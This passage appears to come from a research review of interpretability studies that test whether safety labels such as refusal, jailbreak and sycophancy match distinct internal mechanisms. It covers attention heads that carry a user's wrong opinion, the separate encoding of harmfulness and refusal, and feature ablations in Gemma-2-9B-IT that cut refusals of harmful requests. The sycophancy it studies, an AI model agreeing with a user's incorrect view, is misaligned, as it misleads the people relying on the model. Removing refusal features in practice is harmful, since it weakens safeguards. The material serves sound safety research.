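No published study appears to have taken prompts labelled as refusal, jailbreak or sycophancy, clustered them by attribution, and compared the clusters with the labels. Most circuit work on safety starts from the label. *SafeSeek* extracts circuits by gradient descent on safety datasets, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses attribution patching to find refusal features for seven categories of harm, some of which share features. Arora and colleagues traced many variants of a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice and found a group of neurons whose attribution rises with refusal, but they clustered the neurons rather than the prompts.

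Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a safety label in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. By patching one attention head at a time, they found heads in the earlier layers that carry the opinion to the end of the prompt, before the model retrieves an answer. Disabling a few of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions.

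They then changed how the user expressed the opinion and compared the ten most influential early heads with the original ten.

| Form of influence | Heads in common | Correlation over early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form question without answer letters | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Opinion stated after the model's first answer | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
| Answer described without using its words | 8 of 10 | 0.86 |
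| "Are you sure?" with no alternative answer | 4 of 10 | 0.27 |

The description test is a good example of changing the words while keeping the label. A user who means hydrogen might call it the lightest and most abundant element, so the heads can't be copying the answer from the user's opinion. When the user pushes back without proposing an answer, several other heads seem to suppress the model's original answer. The wording is fairly well controlled here too, since the user begins with "I don't think that's right" whether or not they propose an answer.

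So "sycophancy" seems to cover at least two partly different mechanisms, while different ways of stating an opinion share one. Even sharing four heads is well above chance, because two random sets of ten from the 544 early heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. However, these are average effects for each form of influence. Chen, Ying and colleagues divided the prompts by hand and didn't test whether individual prompts fall into the same groups. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also divides the label, reporting that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise are functionally independent.

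Refusal is confounded with harmfulness, because most requests that models refuse are harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates the two by including harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's hidden states cluster mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at a later position, just before the response. Clusters of the same prompts can therefore match either label, depending on which position is used. Since these are clusters of activations, they show what information is present at each position but not whether the model uses it.

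Ablation gives some causal evidence that not all refusals depend on the same features. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing one set of 250 features from Gemma-2-9B-IT cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals on prompts about the model itself at 100%. Removing another set cut refusals on prompts about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But the classifier that produced these figures looked for typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the responses to prompts about the model, formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40% and deflections rose from 35% to 50%, which means that much of the second effect was a change in how the model declined.

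Clustering safety prompts would also require tight control of their topics. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that ordinary and attack prompts on different topics had attribution graphs with almost no features in common. Prompts with unbalanced topics would therefore probably cluster by topic. If the attacks were mostly about weapons and the ordinary prompts mostly about cooking, those clusters could still have a high ARI against the "jailbreak" label.

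A fair test of "refusal" would use prompts in which harmfulness, the model's decision to refuse or comply, topic and phrasing vary independently. It would also need an output measure that distinguishes refusing from complying. The first token is often a bad choice, because "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to".
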